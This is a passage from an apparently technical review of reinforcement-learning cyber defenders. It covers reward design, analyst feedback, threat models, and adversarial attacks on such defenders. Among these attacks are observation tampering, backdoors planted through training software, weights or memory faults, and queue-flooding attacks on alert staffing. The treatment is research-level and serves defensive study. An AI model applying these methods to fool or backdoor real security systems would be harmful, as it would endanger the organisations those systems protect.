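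They trained each defender with PPO in 25 independent runs, tested it over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and repeated the main experiments with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. To compare defenders trained on different rewards, they counted the machines the attacker held during each step and at its end, and used the larger number. This includes machines that the attacker captures and the defender restores within the same step, which an end-of-step score misses. The table shows the PPO results. In Yawning Titan, the defenders could also place decoys, and the figures are averages over network sizes and over which side moved first.

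| Reward | Machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Machines compromised, MiniCAGE | Restores per episode, MiniCAGE | Impacts on the key server per episode, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: bonus when the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 66 | 0.28 |
| Sparse: bonus when safe, penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 75 | 2.56 |
| Sparse: penalty for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 29 | 4.93 |
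| Dense: penalties for compromises and costly actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 86 | 0.03 |

In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards with a bonus for safety did much better than the dense one. The reward that only penalized the worst outcome did badly, and Bates and colleagues point out that it gives less feedback as the defender improves, because the worst outcome becomes rare. In MiniCAGE the differences were small, and the confidence intervals for the best sparse reward (1.24 to 1.34) and the dense reward (1.31 to 1.51) overlap slightly. The dense reward protected the key server best, and in the worst 5% of cases it left about 2.0 machines compromised, compared with 3.1 for the best sparse reward.

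The experiments show little about false alerts, because the paper describes no simulated users and its score does not count interruptions. Bates and colleagues emphasize that sparse rewards led to fewer Restores in MiniCAGE without any penalty for using them, but the best sparse defender still used 66 in 100 steps. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, both successful sparse rewards produced defenders that restored a machine in every step, compared with 81 steps in 100 for the dense reward. The threshold formula predicts this, because with no penalty for interrupting users ($c=0$), the threshold is zero and any chance of an attack justifies a reset.

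A designer could give the sparse bonus only when no machine is compromised and no user is interrupted. That would still be a trade-off, because one interrupted user would count as exactly as bad as one compromised machine. If acting on a false alert hurts someone, the reward has to set a relative weight for that harm and the harm of an attack, even if the designer never writes the weight down.

### Analysts' verdicts as the reward

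All of these rewards depend on a simulator that knows which machines the attacker holds. Hammar and Stadler note that nobody could calculate their exact reward on a live network, because it depends on whether an attack is under way. The obvious substitute is an analyst's verdict. The defender gains points when an analyst confirms an alert it escalated, and loses points when the analyst closes the alert as harmless.

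Analysts give verdicts only on the alerts they inspect. If a defender learns to skip a type of alert because it was nearly always false, no verdict can correct the policy if attackers later start to trigger that type. An attacker could also cause this deliberately by triggering harmless alerts until the defender learns to skip them. The usual remedy is to inspect some skipped alerts at random, but when attacks are rare this takes a lot of analyst time for each real alert found. If a defender skips 10,000 alerts, 10 of them real, checking a random 200 at ten minutes each takes 33 hours and finds 0.2 real alerts on average. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) instead uses active learning, in which a program selects the alerts whose labels are predicted to be most useful and analysts label those.

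Verdicts can also be wrong. If tired analysts mistakenly close half of the 9 real alerts in the example of 109, the apparent share of real alerts falls from 8.3% to 4.1%. This affects the decision to act about as much as doubling the number of false alerts would.

Analysts may disagree even when they aren't fatigued. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, gave three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications operator the same 2,000 alerts without showing them the recorded verdicts. The analysts escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, and agreed no more often than chance would predict. The one who escalated 62% caught nearly all the alerts recorded as threats, while the one who escalated 17% caught 5%. A defender would learn a very different policy depending on which analyst rewarded it.

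The same study trained a PPO defender on the operator's past alerts, with a reward that included a term for false positives, and tested it on 74,909 later alerts that all had verdicts. When Ghifiardi and Rachman grouped similar alerts and ranked the groups, the defender's top 32 groups contained no harmless alerts. When they ranked alerts one by one, 49.7% of the defender's top 10,487 were real, no better than choosing at random, because about half of the test alerts were real. A method that flags unusual alerts, with no reward, reached 95.9%.

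The analysts' verdicts may contain little independent judgement. The label that the alerting tool attached to each alert predicted the verdict almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Either the tool is excellent or the analysts mostly follow it, and if they mostly follow it, a defender trained on their verdicts would learn to copy the tool. The 0.995 is also hard to reconcile with another of the study's results, in which a simple statistical model that used this label and six other features scored only 0.798.

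Other work on analysts' feedback tests less of the full problem. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a program to rank alerts and pass uncertain ones to a human. It reports 13–16% higher accuracy on critical alerts than its baselines on one public dataset and 60–67% on another. Both datasets are standard research benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how the program would perform with a particular organisation's alerts and analysts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that uses supervised learning to imitate real analysts' past decisions, so it needs no reward. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), lists it as a deployment in a working security centre.

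Designers can reward the investigation as well as the verdict. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) does this for alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. The agent earns one reward for its final verdict and another for each question it asks, based on how well the question targets evidence that matters in the case. This gives far more feedback than a single verdict, but someone has to decide in advance which evidence matters. The agent's questions also do not move the investigation forward during training, so it gets no practice in using earlier answers to choose its next question.

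Even accurate verdicts go out of date. *REFINE* (2026), by engineers at Baidu and academic colleagues, argues that the right decision on an alert depends on an organisation's current priorities, its business and its analysts' appetite for risk, all of which change quickly. Its system gives language-model agents a written triage guide and revises the guide when analysts' decisions diverge from it. Revising a guide is easier than retraining a policy, and people can read the result. A defender trained on last year's verdicts would still follow last year's priorities, which nobody could easily find or edit in its network weights.

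## Stating what the attacker knows and can change

A defender that keeps following last year's priorities also gives an attacker a year to study it. How much that matters depends on what the attacker can learn and do with the knowledge. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and what is out of their reach. A claim that a defender is robust applies only to the attackers in its threat model. McFadden and colleagues judged that 19 of the 66 papers they reviewed made assumptions that a live system could not fully meet. They also found that 36 did not fully deal with changing conditions, most often the behaviour of other parties such as the attacker.

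### What the attacker knows

In the weakest threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the defender, and a good score shows only that the defender beats one script. McFadden and colleagues tested whether such a result holds against a different script in MiniCAGE, which has two scripted attackers. One heads straight for the key server, and the other tries to take over the whole network on the way. Defenders trained against the direct attacker scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against the other, where zero is the best possible score. Neither script reacted to the defender, so the drop came only from facing an unfamiliar attacker.

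The order of moves also belongs in the threat model. Defenders trained to move before the attacker in every step scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was switched. Real intruders don't take turns, so a defender that depends on the order has learned a feature of the simulator.

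A better-informed attacker knows which actions trigger alerts. Many detection rules are public, so an attacker can install the same product the defender uses and learn which tools set it off. They can then pick methods that trigger few or no alerts, or methods whose alerts look like the ones normal users cause, but they still have to guess which alerts the defender will act on.

The best-informed attacker, called a white-box attacker, can read the weights of the defender's policy. A black-box attacker cannot read them, but is often stronger than the name suggests, because they may still be able to run a copy of the defender as often as they like or train a substitute for it.

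### Attackers who only use their own moves

The attacker in *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, could not read the defender's weights or directly alter its readings. It could affect the defender only by making ordinary moves in the network, which was the 13-machine network of the second CAGE Challenge, with simulated users active throughout. The attacker started on one user's machine and tried to take a key server offline.

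Meijer trained a defender with PPO for 4 million steps against the two scripted attackers and then froze it. The new attacker first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that did nothing, because otherwise it struggled to learn which moves were possible. It then trained for 2 million steps against the frozen defender. The table gives the results over 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps each.

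| Attacker | Defender's average score | Attacker gained privileged access to the key server | Defender kept the server running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Scripted, explores the network | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Scripted, heads for the server | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The defender often saved the server only by resetting it just as the attacker was about to attack. When Meijer lengthened the episodes to 150 steps, the share in which the server survived fell to 49.4%.

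This defender lost 5 points for every Restore, so its average of 0.0 with users at work (first row) means that it almost never reset a machine because of them. It had learned to leave harmless activity alone but still lost to an attacker that had studied it. The attacker relied partly on diversion. It returned to user machines it already held, triggered new alerts there that were true, and gained a step elsewhere in the network while the defender dealt with them.

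The test covered one defender on one small network. The defender was not especially strong, and would have scored close to the 12th-ranked entry in the original competition. The attacker also had the equivalent of 20,000 full episodes to practise in. No intruder could make that many attempts on a live network unnoticed, but they could on their own copy if the defender were a commercial product, which is the situation Meijer has in mind. As remedies, Meijer suggests training against learned attackers and using methods that look for a strategy with a guaranteed worst case, but tested neither.

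An attacker needs no more power than this to hide among users' false alerts. Nguyen's trained attackers hid by concentrating on SSH, and defenders trained on noisy alerts outperformed no defence by at most one machine. An attacker can also set off harmless alerts in bulk until the inspection budget runs out.

### Making ordinary activity look hostile

Some attackers want the defender to act. If a defender can block traffic and reset machines, an attacker who makes normal work look like an intrusion can get the defender to shut down its own organisation's services.

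Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this attacker an unusually explicit threat model. The attacker holds some machines and can drop, delay, replay, insert or alter part of the records that reach the defender. Four limits apply:

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \frac{|C|}{d} \le \kappa, \qquad \Delta \le \Delta_{\max}, \qquad \frac{|D_{\text{poison}}|}{|D|} \le \rho$$

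Here $\delta_t$ is the change to the readings at time $t$, $C$ is the set of data channels the attacker controls out of a total of $d$, $\Delta$ is the delay they can add, and $D_{\text{poison}}$ is the false data they can insert into the historical records $D$. The attacker cannot take over every machine, block every data source, break encryption or tamper with the defender's software.

The proposed defence uses past records to estimate which kinds of event cause which others. It uses these estimates to build a map of permitted steps, so the defender cannot cut off a machine after a first alert without gathering more evidence. Two policies trained by reinforcement learning then choose among the permitted steps. One earns reward mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. A human decides if the policies disagree too much or if the explanation's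 quality score is too low.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. The system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors, and it caught more attacks (96.1% against 90.5% to 94.1%). It wrongly flagged 59.4% of harmless records without the causal map and 21.2% without the cautious policy. Both rates are much higher than those of the existing detectors, so the map and the cautious policy may partly be correcting a weakness in the rest of the system.

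The experiment does not measure provoked overreaction. The records were fixed, so no attacker responded to the defender, and the results include no error rate for any value of the four limits. The published rates also imply that about 85% of the test records were attacks, far more than on a real network. In the earlier example, with 10 hostile events among 10,000, the same rates would produce about 10 true alerts and 180 false ones a day, so about 5% of alerts would be real. The best of the three existing detectors would produce about 840 false alerts. The improvement is large, but 180 wrongful interventions a day would still be too many for a system that acts alone.

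The paper guarantees that, for any rule that decides when to act, a disturbance can raise the false-positive rate by no more than the total variation distance between normal and disturbed readings. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.05, a rate of 1.8% can rise to 6.8% at most. However, the four limits do not keep this distance small. Suppose a sensor always reads 5.00 on harmless machines and the attacker shifts every reading to 5.01. The change is tiny, but the two distributions no longer overlap, so the distance is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the false-positive rate.

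An attacker can also exploit this caution. Each disagreement between the two policies sends a case to a human, so an attacker who can cause disagreements can use up analysts' time and delay the response to a real intrusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related cases and capping how many each analyst receives, but they did not test either.

### Altering what the defender sees

Early experiments gave the attacker direct control over some of the defender's readings. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained defenders on an emulated network of 32 machines, three of which the attacker controlled from the start. The defender could isolate and repair a machine, reconnect one, or move the key server. When the attacker did not tamper with the readings, defenders trained with two different algorithms saved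 21 and 20 machines.

The attacker then changed two readings at each training step, making one clean machine look compromised and one compromised machine look clean. It chose the pair that would best steer the defender away from its current top-rated action. With these changes, the defenders saved only 3.3 and 4.9 machines on average.

One false positive among 32 machines is an error rate of about 3%. Nyberg and Johnson's learned defenders kept most flags safe at much higher error rates, but those errors were random. Random errors largely cancel out over a long training run, whereas an attacker can place every error where it does the most damage. A defender that tolerates a simulator's random false alerts may therefore have little resistance to an attacker who chooses them.

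Limiting what the attacker could change helped more than limiting what it knew. When the attacker could falsify only two particular machines in each direction, the damage shrank, although the defenders still saved less than half as many machines as they did without an attack. The attack was only slightly weaker when the attacker had no access to the model and had to train a stand-in, even if the stand-in used a different algorithm. Flipping the sign of 5% of the rewards only delayed learning. Slightly increasing the reward for actions that were already doing well made training much less vulnerable, but the team called these results preliminary.

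*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) moved to a network of 100 machines and an attacker that had no access to the defender's model and could see only 34 or 51 of the machines. Seeing more of the network generally made the attack more effective. Under the strongest attack, which altered up to four readings per step, the defender lost the key server in almost every run.

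Their defence, called inversion, tries to undo the tampering. For each observation, the defender looks for the few changes to the readings that would make its preferred action look best, and trains on the corrected version. This cut the share of runs in which it lost the server to below 30% on average, even when the defender guessed the wrong number of false readings. Inversion usually did little harm when there was no attack, but it slowed training considerably because the defender had to check every machine at every step. It also corrects readings towards what the defender already believes, so it could remove evidence that is surprising but true. The attacker in these tests did not adjust its tampering to get around inversion, so the 30% is not a worst case.

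Whether such an attacker is realistic is disputed. Meijer argues that an intruder would not normally have access to the logs behind the defender's readings, and that an organisation could check them for tampering anyway. This objection is weaker for what a machine reports about itself, because an intruder who fully controls the machine may well control those reports. In the restricted 2018 tests, the machines that falsely looked clean were ones the attacker held from the start, but those that falsely looked compromised were not. To make a machine falsely look compromised, an intruder would need access to central records or would have to send the machine traffic that looked hostile.

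All this tampering took place during training, so it would threaten a defender that keeps learning from live data, but not one that stopped learning after training in a clean simulator.

### Planting hidden behaviour

A frozen policy can still carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker activates with a particular trigger. In a network defender, a harmless-looking combination of alerts might cause the policy to do nothing. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the policy performs normally until the trigger appears. A trigger consisting of one exact combination of 30 yes-or-no readings would be one of about a billion possibilities.

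Most earlier research on backdoors assumed that the attacker fully controls training. Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, argues that this is unrealistic and demonstrates three attacks that need less access. One works through a supporting software component used in training, another changes the finished weights, and the third induces errors in the memory of the computer that runs the agent. The memory attack works even if nobody tampered with training. An organisation that buys a trained defender, or builds one with other people's software, therefore has to include its suppliers and hardware in the threat model.

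The attacks got past leading methods for cleaning up a backdoored agent and kept its normal performance high. Some defences look for triggers in the agent's observations, but they can miss a trigger made of ordinary-looking features. Vyas's detector, Neural Watchdog, instead monitors activity inside the neural network. In a simple grid world, basic classifiers using this activity scored up to 0.98 at telling triggered observations from normal ones (guessing scores 0.5).

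A detector with that score might, for example, catch 90% of triggered steps and wrongly flag 5% of normal ones. Over a 500-step CAGE 4 episode with no trigger, it would raise about 25 false alarms about the defender, in addition to those about the network. Vyas tested the attacks and the detector only in grid worlds and Atari games, and left network defence to future work. The thesis shows that backdoors are possible with modest access, but the size of the risk to a network defender is still unknown.

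### Is it worth assuming an all-knowing attacker?

A defender that can withstand an attacker who knows its policy can also withstand less informed attackers with the same powers. The experiments suggest that secrecy offers little protection. Han and colleagues concluded in 2019 that keeping the model secret is not an effective defence, and Meijer's attacker won without seeing any weights. But in both cases the attacker could practise on the real network or an accurate map of part of it. An outsider who had to guess the network's layout would probably do worse.

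Assuming that the attacker has unlimited power is less useful than assuming that they have complete knowledge. If the attacker can rewrite every reading, the readings contain no information, as with Nyberg and Johnson's sensors at a 100% false-positive rate. Every defender then fails, so the test does not show which defenders are better. A useful threat model can assume that the attacker knows the policy while stating exactly which machines, records and software they can reach.

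Training defenders against a wider range of attackers can also make them worse against some of those attackers. In MiniCAGE, defenders trained on a mixture of the two scripts scored better against the exploring attacker than defenders trained only on the direct one (−79.2 compared with −104.1), but worse against the direct attacker (−40.2 compared with −19.0).

The earlier example with two types of alert shows when the price is worth paying. Always inspecting type A catches 90% of attacks, or none if the attacker knows the policy, while a coin toss catches half either way. If $q$ is the probability that an attacker knows the policy, the coin is better when

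$$0.5 > 0.9(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 44\%$$

This counts every attack as equally harmful. If an attacker who has studied the defender does five times as much damage as one who has not, the coin prevents more damage once $q$ passes about 14%. $q$ may well be above 14% for a product that anyone can buy and test at home. It could be lower for a policy that one company trained on its own alerts and never released, at least until an intruder has had time to watch how the defender responds.

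## Training an attacker against a fixed defender

To estimate what such an intruder might achieve, researchers can hold the defender's policy fixed and use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. Meijer's attacker, which beat a fixed defender on a small simulated network, was trained this way.

An attacker is much easier to train against a fixed defender because the defender's behaviour doesn't change. The attacker can treat the defender as part of the environment and learn through ordinary reinforcement learning. The aim is to get close to the best response, which is the most effective strategy against that defender.

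Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed how effective training against a fixed opponent can be, using simulated robots that competed at simple sports. In one game a runner had to get past a blocker. A blocker trained against the frozen runner won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in positions that confused the runner's policy. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims. So an attacker does not have to be good at the ordinary task, and a defender that beats every normal opponent may still have a weakness that an attacker can find with little training.

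Researchers who study alerts have been slow to adopt such tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 works, lists robustness to attackers among the field's persistent gaps.

### An alert queue with almost no slack

The most complete example for alerts is the test in *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). The defender was a learned staffing policy that decides each hour how much extra analyst time to bring in. It came from earlier work with the US Army Research Lab, and US defence agencies were potential users.

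The simulator copies a real security centre's first check of each alert, which takes about 15 seconds and decides whether the alert needs a detailed investigation. Ten analysts spend 80% of their time on these checks, so they can inspect $10 \times 240 \times 0.8 = 1{,}920$ alerts an hour. Alerts arrive at random, averaging 1,919 an hour.

The spare capacity is therefore one alert an hour. The regular analysts would need about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to clear 1,000 extra alerts. Security centres choose such a narrow margin because a wider one would leave analysts idle. They handle surges first by using the other 20% of analysts' time, normally spent on reports and training, and then by calling in more staff.

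The defender has a budget of 28,800 extra inspections, or 120 hours of one analyst's work, for each two-week period (336 hours). It can use at most 2,400 in an hour and has to use them in blocks of 60, because an analyst who is called in works for at least 15 minutes. The centre considers it unacceptable for alerts to take more than four hours on average to deal with. In the model, a four-hour average corresponds to a queue of 4,350 alerts, and the normal one-hour average to a queue of 1,175.

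The defender observes the backlog $b$, the number of hours left $n$ and its remaining extra inspections $x$. It then chooses how many inspections $d$ to add, and receives the reward $-f(b-d) + q(x,n)$. The function $q$ is a small bonus for saving inspections, which speeds up training, and $f$ is the cost of the backlog:

$$f(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 1175 \\ \dfrac{z-1175}{3175} & 1175 < z < 4350 \\ 1 & z \ge 4350 \end{cases}$$

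The defender was originally trained only against a fixed attacker that added alerts at random. Shah and colleagues then froze the defender and trained a new attacker whose only move was to add alerts to the queue. This attacker sees everything the defender sees, plus the number of alerts it has left to send, $y$. Each hour it chooses how many to send. Its reward is $f(b-d) + q(y,n)$, so it gains whatever the defender loses from the backlog, plus a bonus for saving alerts. It is unusually well informed, since a real intruder could rarely see how much analyst time a security centre had left.

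A long alert queue helps an intruder because rushed analysts check less carefully and reach the important alert later. The simulator contains no intrusion, so it measures delay, not how many attacks succeed.

### Results against the trained attacker

Shah and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each two-week contest. The times in the table are average times to deal with an alert.

| Defender | Attacker's alerts | Daily limit | Batch size | Result |
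|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28,800 | 2,057 | 60 | Under two hours throughout |
| Original | 28,800 | None | 60 | Under two hours in 97% of hours, never over three |
| Original | 31,680 | 2,262 | 60 | Over four hours in 22% of hours |
| Original | 28,800 | 2,057 | 30 | Over four hours in 12% of hours |
| Retrained | 28,800 | 2,057 | 30 | Under two hours in 95% of hours |

With equal budgets and batches of 60, the attacker never raised the time above four hours. This result surprised the researchers because the defender had never trained against an opponent that reacted to it.

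Increasing alerts by only 10% changed the outcome. Once the defender has used its whole budget, the attacker's extra 2,880 alerts go unanswered and raise the normal queue from 1,175 to 4,055, slightly below the limit of 4,350. Ordinary arrivals vary by about 800 alerts either way over two weeks, and absent analysts reduce capacity, so chance probably decides which runs cross the limit. In runs with few ordinary alerts, the defender had inspections left and kept the queue under control.

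### How small batches drain the budget

The designers of the original defender had assumed that attackers also send alerts in multiples of 60, though real attackers need not do so. Shah and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the attacker send batches of 30.

Suppose the defender answers each batch of 30 alerts with a block of 60 inspections, and the 30 surplus inspections are wasted. After 480 such exchanges the defender has no inspections left, while the attacker still has 14,400 alerts and needs only 3,175 to raise the queue from its normal level to the limit.

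The actual contest was more constrained, because two weeks contain only 336 hourly decisions and the attacker could send only 2,057 alerts a day. If it sent them in amounts that made the defender overshoot by 30 inspections every hour, the defender would spend about 2,777 inspections a day and run out after 10.4 days. The attacker's remaining alerts would push the queue over its limit a day and a half later and keep it there for the last two days, or 15% of the period. The measured figure was 12%.

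Both sums assume that the surplus inspections are wasted, but whether they are depends on the length of the queue. If many ordinary alerts are waiting, the surplus inspections clear some of them, and the queue ends up 30 alerts shorter than before the attack. Inspections are wasted when the queue runs empty and analysts have nothing to inspect, as Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2020) explain in the journal version of *Two Can Play That Game*. A defender therefore loses little to this attack if it tolerates a moderate queue, but a lot if it hurries to clear every small rise.

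Shah and colleagues then retrained the defender on episodes from the new attacker. The defender learned to wait for a longer queue before calling for help, and kept the time under two hours in 95% of hours. They trained more attackers against the new policy, with batches as small as a single alert, and none worked. The procedure is a simplified form of the double oracle method, which keeps a growing set of strategies for both sides and solves the game between them.

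### Who has more to spend

Shah and colleagues proved that, when the regular analysts' capacity is constant, no amount of retraining would help against an attacker with a large enough budget. They score the defender by its worst hour, from 0 if the queue never exceeds 1,175 to −1 if it reaches 4,350.

Suppose first that the attacker has 4,800 more alerts than the defender has extra inspections, or 33,600 against 28,800. It sends 2,400 an hour for 14 hours. In that time, with a probability of at least 99.8%, more than 26,290 ordinary alerts arrive. The regular analysts can inspect 26,880, so they can absorb at most 590 of the attacker's alerts. Even if the defender uses its entire budget, at least

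$$33{,}600 - 28{,}800 - 590 = 4{,}210$$

alerts remain, and the defender's expected score is about −0.95. Neither a learned policy nor a hand-written rule can avoid this.

If the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's, the defender can protect the queue by picking a threshold $B$ and adding one inspection for each alert above it. As long as ordinary alerts alone would not have pushed the queue past $B$, the excess comes from the attacker. The defender then never adds more inspections than the attacker has sent alerts, so its budget cannot run out first.

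The remaining risk is that ordinary alerts push the queue past $B$ by chance. That can happen only during an unbroken busy stretch of at least $B/\mu$ hours, where $\mu$ is the regular capacity of 1,920 an hour. A period of $N$ hours has room for at most $N\mu/B$ such stretches, and in each one the queue stays below $B$ with a probability of at least $1 - 1/B$. If the queue stays below $B$ throughout, the score is no worse than $-f(B)$. Otherwise the proof assumes the worst, −1. The expected score is therefore at least

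$$(1-f(B))\left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)^{N\mu/B} - 1$$

Shah and colleagues print the first factor as $1+f(B)$, but their reasoning and worked example require $1-f(B)$. For $B = 1{,}500$, $f(B)$ is 0.10, the chance of staying below the threshold is at least 75%, and the guaranteed score is about −0.33. This guarantee is weak because it allows up to a one-in-four chance of the worst outcome. It also requires the attacker to send at most 2,400 alerts an hour and to send them in multiples of 60. The batch attack broke the second condition.

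Given the theorem, the important question is the attacker's real budget. The 31,680 alerts that beat the original defender amount to 94 an hour, less than 5% of the ordinary flow, and a script could easily generate that many. The defender's 28,800 inspections take 120 hours of paid work. Under these assumptions, a determined attacker should usually win. But in the model every alert takes 15 seconds to inspect, while a real centre could close thousands of near-identical alerts together. Grouping alerts well might therefore help the defender more than a better staffing policy would.

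### Simple rules against the learned policy

Shah and colleagues also trained attackers against two hand-written rules. S1 is the rule from the theorem, with the threshold set at 2,233 alerts, or two hours. S2 has the same threshold but reacts more strongly, bringing the queue back to 1,175 alerts each time.

When the attacker had an equal budget and no daily limit, the time reached three to four hours in the worst runs of both rules but stayed under three hours in the learned policy's worst run. But against batches of 30, S1 worked well without training, while S2 ran out of inspections and its queue grew out of control. The original learned policy also failed, but after retraining, its average queue was shorter than S1's.

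Learning helped, but not by a wide margin, and only after the researchers had found the attack. S1's two-hour threshold may also have put it at a disadvantage, because it lets the queue stay at the edge of the best band. The researchers tested only this threshold, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap. A manager can understand and adjust a single-number rule far more easily than a neural network, and Shah and colleagues consider the simple rules realistic candidates for deployment.

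### When the attacker fails

A successful attack proves that the defender has a weakness. A failed one is much harder to interpret. Let $J(\pi_{\text{def}}, \pi_{\text{att}})$ be the expected score of a defender with policy $\pi_{\text{def}}$ against an attacker with policy $\pi_{\text{att}}$, and let $\hat{\pi}_{\text{att}}$ be the attacker that training produced. Then

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{att}}} J(\pi_{\text{def}}, \pi_{\text{att}}) \;\le\; J(\pi_{\text{def}}, \hat{\pi}_{\text{att}})$$

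The test measures only how much damage the trained attacker does, and the defender's true worst case may be worse. For this reason, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) treats the winnings of an opponent trained against a Liar's Poker program as a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win.

The queue experiment probably contains an example of the gap. In the version without a daily limit, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the attacker could have sent all 28,800 alerts in the first hour. The defender can add only 2,400 inspections an hour, so the queue would have stayed over the limit for about ten hours whatever the defender did. The trained attacker never did this, perhaps because its reward included a bonus for saving alerts. But the same training method did find successful attacks when the attacker had 10% more alerts or smaller batches, so it was not too weak in general.

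Researchers can measure how far a trained attacker falls short of the best response in games small enough for a computer to calculate that response exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this for Leduc poker and Liar's Dice in *Approximate Exploitability*, and their trained attackers achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of the possible gain. In a larger poker game, the trained attacker achieved only 69% against a player who always calls, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge achieved 99%. Against a player who moves at random, the trained attacker achieved 99% and the older method 65%. Using either method alone would therefore have underestimated how much an attacker could gain against one of the two players.

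In network defence, how strong a fixed defender looks can depend on the reward used to train the attacker. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers against the winning defender from the second CAGE Challenge, which they kept fixed. One attacker earned the points the defender lost for compromised machines, and it disrupted the key server in 3% of steps. Another, with the same moves on the same network, earned points for each stage of progress towards disrupting the server, and it disrupted the server in 65% of steps.

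An attacker's success also depends on the moves available to it. A second defender, KEEP, held off every trained attacker on the original network. Potteiger and colleagues then gave the attacker two new moves: a flood of traffic that ties up a machine, and an exploit that defenders notice 10% of the time instead of 95%. With these, it disrupted the server in 63% of steps. Retraining KEEP cut this to zero, but KEEP was tested against the same attacker it had just trained on. KEEP's score against one of the original scripted attackers fell only from −14.9 to −21.2.

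Other studies suggest that a new attacker would often succeed. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner until the original blocker won only about 10% of games, then trained a new blocker that beat the runner at least as often as before. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put a program for the board game Go through nine rounds of attack and retraining. Three of the intermediate versions looked robust, but the last attacker beat all three, so the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version, won 81% of its games against that version, though it did worse when the program searched further ahead. Shah and colleagues found no further attack after one round of retraining, but this is therefore only modest evidence that their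 defender is robust, even though their queue is far simpler than Go.

Attackers' failure to beat a defender is more informative when researchers train more of them, with more varied settings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested simulated robots against attackers that slightly altered their sensor readings. They tried 432 training settings for one type of attacker on six kinds of defence, and the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence rarely did so against another. They used 2,328 attackers per defender, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier studies. They also found that average scores could favour a defender that performed very badly against a few attackers, and recommend reporting the worst results. Researchers can also add other kinds of attacker, such as the language-model agents in *Trident*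 (2026), which write their own attack scripts.

It also helps to report how much training the attacker needed, which Timbers and colleagues suggest as a separate measure of strength. Meijer's attacker needed about two-thirds as many training steps as the defender it beat, while 3% was enough for the robots.

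## Training defender and attacker against each other

Shah and colleagues retrained their defender once, on one successful attack. Other researchers train new attackers and defenders in turn until neither side gains much by changing strategy. The resulting defender usually has to act partly at random, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

### Why a fixed ranking invites evasion

Suricata gives each type of alert a priority, with 1 the most urgent. An attacker can evade a defender that simply inspects priority 1 alerts first. In the main experiment of Tong and colleagues, normal users raised about 48,100 priority 1 alerts every half hour and the defender could inspect at most 1,500 alerts, so it would never have reached priority 2. Four of the seven attacks raised no priority 1 alerts, so an attacker who knew the ranking could have used those four without ever being inspected. With a different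 order, other attacks would escape inspection instead.

Suppose the defender can again inspect only one of two alert types each day, and a missed attack does 6 points of damage if it raises type A and 3 if it raises type B. If the defender always inspects A, the attacker uses the type B attack and does 3 points of damage a day. If the defender always inspects B, the attacker uses the type A attack and does 6. If the defender inspects A with probability $x$, the expected damage is $6(1-x)$ from the type A attack and $3x$ from the type B attack. These are equal at $x = 2/3$, where either attack does 2 points of damage a day on average, compared with up to 3 if the defender inspects each type with equal probability.

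Training the defender and attacker against each other can lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Because the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives it the best guaranteed result against an attacker who knows that strategy.

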